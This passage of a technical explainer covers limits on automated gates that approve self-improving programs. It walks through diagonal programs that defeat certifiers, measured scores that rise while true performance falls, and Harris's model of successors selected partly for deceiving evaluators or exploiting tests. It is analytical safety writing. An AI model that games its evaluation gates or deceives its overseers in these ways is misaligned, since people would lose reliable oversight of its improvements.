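$$\text{complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1$$

A certifier can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by approving everything, but Theorem 1 states that no certifier is both.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. For any certifier $V$, we can write a program $q$ that runs $V$ on $p$ and $q$ and then does the opposite of what the verdict requires:

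| Verdict on $q$ | Output of $q$ | Score of $q$ | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0 | $V$ approved a non-improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | $V$ rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

To run $V$ on itself, $q$ needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists. In the greenhouse, $q$ would tend the plants well if the gate rejected it and neglect them if the gate approved it.

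The same argument works for any score, such as an expected harvest, that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. A computer has checked the proof in Lean.

For certifiers alone, the result is close to Rice's theorem, but the new proof constructs a particular program that the gate gets wrong, which lets the argument extend to gates with an easier task.

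### Search, chance and secrecy

Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement on a list of candidates, if the list contains any, instead of judging every candidate. It is also allowed to read the code of the program that generates the list.

This does not help, because the generator can put a program $q$ first and fill the rest of the list with copies of $p$. This time, $q$ outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise. If the search selects $q$, it has selected a program no better than $p$. If it selects a copy of $p$ or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

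Even a gate that tosses coins, so that no candidate can predict its verdict, cannot both always finish and be wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs. If it could, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and give the more likely verdict. That program would always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective, because a system that sees which of its proposals pass can gradually learn to predict the gate's decisions.

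These are all worst-case results, so they do not show that useful gates are impossible or that most proposals will be designed to defeat them. But they become more relevant as the system making the proposals gets better at modelling its judge.

### What a proof-based gate must miss

A gate can remain sound by giving up completeness. For example, it can approve a replacement only if the proposal includes a proof, in a fixed and sound proof system, that $J(q)>J(p)$, as the original Gödel machine does. Such a gate never approves a non-improvement, but it must miss infinitely many improvements.

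To see why, let $q$ be a program that outputs 1. It is an improvement on $p$ exactly when $p$ never outputs 1. If the proof system could prove every true statement of this kind, we could find out whether any given program outputs 1 by running it while searching for a proof that it never will. Eventually, either the program would output 1 or the search would find a proof. But this is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop, and no general method solves either. So the proof system must fail to prove some improvements. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add them to the gate as a list of exceptions and again have a complete method, which is impossible.

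With this simple score, the gate can always verify that $q$ outputs 1 by running it, but it sometimes cannot prove that the current program $p$ will run forever without producing anything. This limit is separate from the Löbian obstacle, which concerns an agent's trust in its successor's proofs.

### A perfect test and a falling score

A sound and complete gate is possible if programs are scored only on what they output within a time limit. Let $J_T$ be 1 if a program outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are also limited, the gate can run every candidate for $T$ steps and select one that scores higher than the current program. It never selects a program that doesn't improve $J_T$, and it always finds an improvement if the proposals include one.

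The program that defeated the earlier gates now fails. To do the opposite of what the gate predicts, it would have to run the whole search, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it would run out of time and score 0. This supports Schmidhuber's reply that Rice's theorem matters less for a real machine with limited resources.

However, the guarantee covers only the measured score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a sequence of programs in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. With six tasks, there are three updates:

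| Program | Solves in time | Solves too late | Does not solve | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The true score counts every task a program eventually solves, and the measured score counts only those it solves within the time limit. Each update makes the program solve one task faster and stop solving another. The gate detects the gain but not the loss, because the old program had not solved the lost task in time either.

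In the greenhouse, the six tasks could be six beds of slow-growing tomatoes that ripen just after a 100-day trial ends. Each of three new programs replants one bed with cress, which is ready in time, and abandons another. The gate would approve all three programs, leaving the grower with three productive beds instead of six. Nobody would have tampered with a sensor, and every success the gate counted would be real.

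Occasional longer trials would expose the loss. If the trials ran long enough to include the tomatoes, the measured scores would be 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the gate would reject all three updates. But longer trials also end, and a system that can predict when they will happen might adapt to them. How quickly the true score could then fall is an open question.

The impossibility theorems apply only to gates that a computer can run, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends basing some decisions on judgements from outside the automated loop, but it does not show that people would judge correctly. If a program could predict all of the grower's verdicts, Theorem 1 would apply to that program, so the grower would also make mistakes. A grower with ten minutes to inspect the greenhouse also has a time limit.

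### Programs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies what happens over many generations when AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones get more computing power. A program's fitness $f$ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that $m$ designs $n$, then

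$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

People control $f$ but not $Q$, which depends on how the programs work. The formula does not guarantee that fitness will rise. If each program designs only programs worse than itself, fitness can fall towards zero.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level, $f^*$, if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Locked copies therefore preserve the fitness that earlier generations reached, and the fitter ones multiply faster. If one locked program has a fitness of 2 and all the others have a fitness of 1, its share can grow from one in a thousand to about half in ten generations.

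The connection to what people want is a single function, $\mu(f)$, which gives the expected benefit to people of a program with fitness $f$. If μ is continuous from 0 to $f^*$, and the two conditions on fitness hold, then the population's expected benefit approaches the value of μ at the top:

$$\sum_n x_n(t)\,\mu(f_n)\;\to\;\mu(f^*)$$

where $x_n(t)$ is program $n$'s share of the population. The theorem does not require $\mu(f^*)$ to be high. Suppose fitness in the greenhouse is the number of 1s in 100 days. Suppose also that the expected harvest rises steadily up to a fitness of 80, then falls to nothing at 100, because only programs that alter the sensor score that high. This function is continuous, so if programs can reach a fitness of 100, the theorem shows that the expected harvest will approach zero.

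The alignment assumption is therefore that μ is high at $f^*$. This is hard to check in advance, because people can observe μ only for programs that already exist. A grower who has seen fitness levels from 50 to 80 has found that fitter programs produce more food, but has no data on the programs that selection will eventually favour.

Without continuity, a high value of μ at $f^*$ may not help, because μ could be high only at $f^*$ itself and programs might approach $f^*$ without reaching it. If benefit has no lower limit, a tiny share of bad programs can also outweigh all the others. Harris gives the example of benefit equal to $\log f$, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. Expected benefit can then be minus infinity even as almost the entire population approaches the highest fitness.

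If fitness has no upper limit, the theorem does not apply. Extremely fit programs can keep appearing, each outgrowing all the earlier locked copies while most of its own successors have a fitness of zero. Average fitness can then become arbitrarily high even though a large share of the population remains useless or harmful.

Harris also models what happens if people reward programs partly for seeming useful. Fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. Under the same two conditions on fitness, both parts approach their highest reachable levels. The model leaves out communication between programs and any adaptation to people's behaviour, so it simplifies how deception might spread.

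Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs would then no longer be selected for deceiving human evaluators, but they would still be selected for exploiting the tests. If the grower allocates computing power by the sensor's readings, programs can still gain by putting up the photograph, though no longer by persuading the grower that dead plants are healthy.
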